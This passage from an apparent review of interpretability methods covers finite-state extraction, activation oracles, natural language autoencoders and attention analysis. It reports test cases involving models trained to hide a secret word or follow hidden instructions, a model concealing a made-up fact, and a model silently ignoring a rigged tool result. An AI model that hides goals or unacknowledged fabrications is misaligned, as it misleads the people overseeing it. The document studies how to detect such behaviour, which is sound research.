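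The states also had no names, and Koul and colleagues had not yet worked out what the states or the observation codes meant in any of the Atari games. In the terms used earlier, the machine makes decisions traceable without making the memory readable. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that merging states can make the memory harder to read because it can combine states that mean different things. They started from the unmerged machine and simplified it in ways that kept the important decision points.

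Another approach queries the network instead of sorting its states. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) describes an algorithm that tests how the network responds to chosen inputs, builds a candidate machine and refines it whenever their outputs differ. The paper extends this approach from recurrent networks to Transformers. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies extraction to partially observable tasks, building controllers that match a recurrent agent's decisions as closely as possible on sampled episodes. Software can then verify properties of the controller. However, according to *Differentiable Exact Learning*, a proof about an extracted machine applies to the original network only under further conditions. Matching sampled episodes also does not guarantee a match elsewhere,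 as the Breakout agent showed.

### Translating vectors into sentences

Newer methods use one language model to read the activations of another, which are the vectors it computes as it runs. Latent memories such as ElasticMem store vectors of this kind, but most experiments so far have read activations on ordinary text rather than stored memories.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert a model's activations into the input of a second copy of the model and ask that copy a question about them in plain English. They train the second copy, called the oracle, on about a million examples with known answers. One test used models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored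 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

An oracle gives an answer whether or not the activations contain one, and without any measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate how far to trust an answer. For free-text answers, the best method was to sample twenty and count how many agreed. An oracle can also wrongly answer "no". *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words.

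A natural language autoencoder describes a vector in words without needing a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to write the description and another to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Both models learn to make the rebuilt vector match the original. After training, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

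Such a description can reveal something nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied, which led the researchers to faulty training data. Editing a description can also change the model's behaviour. When the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description of a half-finished poem and added the resulting change to its activations, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

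The descriptions contained many false details, and the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. A description of a passage about Korean history might name a king or a book that the passage never mentions. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme or recurred at neighbouring words.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce these errors by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. This made the claims more accurate when done briefly at the end of training, but made the descriptions vague when done throughout. They also tested whether the descriptions revealed that a model had made up a fact and not admitted it. Honest transcripts triggered a false alarm only about 1% of the time, but that rate applies to one narrow judgement, and the test's results varied a great deal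 between training runs.

False readings are also common for some words and rare for others. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of one group of models unrelated to that word, while most other words seldom appeared by mistake. A correct reading of "book" is therefore weak evidence that the method detected it in the model.

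The system in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a text of up to 64 tokens from a single vector, and another model then answers questions from that text. Further training favours reconstructions that support correct answers and preserve names and numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system scored 0.62 on vectors from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier system.

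A test on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes shows how much a reader can get wrong. The figures are percentages:

| Reader | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex | Key finding recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 8 | 87 | 32 | 100 | 4 |
| Activation oracle | 1 | 99 | 33 | 99 | 1 |
| LatentQA | 9 | 90 | 39 | 100 | 2 |
| New system, before further training | 0 | 6 | 49 | 96 | 11 |
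| New system, after further training | 3 | 10 | 27 | 70 | 12 |
| Answers without any vector | 0 | 0 | 20 | 70 | 0 |

The new system invented far fewer names, mainly because it usually gave none. After the further training, it identified the patient's sex no more often than a model that had received no information about the patient. All the readers did better with the general complaint, which they recovered about half the time. They might therefore reveal that an agent's memory concerns somebody's health, but not reliably whose health or what the doctor found. NextMem's decoder, which works from 15 vectors instead of one, made similar errors only on longer passages.

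An accurate description also does not show what the model will do. Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment in which several ways of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript alone at predicting whether a changed prompt would change the model's behaviour.

### Attention weights as evidence

Attention weights need no extra training to read, but an entry's contribution to the summary depends on its vector as well as its weight. A weight of 0.9 on the number 0.1 adds 0.09 to the summary, while a weight of 0.1 on the number 5 adds 0.5. If a RoomKG agent that uses attention puts a weight of 0.9 on the entry that places Sarah in the kitchen, its answer may therefore still depend more on other entries.

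By this point, an LSTM or Transformer has also mixed information between the entries in the queue, so the vector at the position of a wall may carry information about Sarah from another entry. The layers after attention can then ignore whatever attention retrieves.

A case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how attention can mislead. They had Claude Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. A separate analysis of how internal features contributed to the answer supported this. It also found that the model attended to both numbers, but more strongly to its own. An inspector who saw attention on the tool's result might have assumed that the answer came from the tool.

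### Labour and completeness

One command prints everything in a symbolic store. At eight tokens per entry, a full RoomKG store of 512 facts comes to about 4,100 tokens, which a person could read in roughly 15 minutes.

Reading the same information from a hidden state would require labelled episodes and a probe for each of the 36 things, and the probes would still reveal only locations. If the state also recorded that Sarah had her coat on, researchers would discover this only if they thought to train a probe for coats. The decoder for the DNC's memory slots likewise needed thousands of labelled examples.

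Researchers who inspect a whole network by hand do not have to choose in advance which facts to look for, but the work is slow and may leave gaps. Taufeeque and colleagues examined every channel of their Sokoban network and could not label 21 of the 96. That network has only about 1.3 million parameters, and its grid layout, which the single vector of an ordinary LSTM lacks, makes it unusually easy to match numbers with squares.

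Natural language autoencoders need neither labels nor a list of questions, but they take a lot of compute. Training one for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so if a language model held the 512 RoomKG facts as activations at 4,100 token positions, describing every position would take about two million tokens. The descriptions would still be incomplete, because training does not reward mentioning details that contribute little to rebuilding the activation vector. Their content also depends on which layer they come from. Bazzani and Mossing found six secret words that showed up more reliably in an early layer than in the one their autoencoder was trained on.

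A printed fact store doesn't show why a neural controller kept some facts and dropped others. Probes and edits could help explain this too. The best transfer controller in RoomKG has less than 1% as many parameters as the Sokoban network, and the facts it works on already have names. A researcher could edit its vector for Sarah or the kitchen and see which facts it then keeps.
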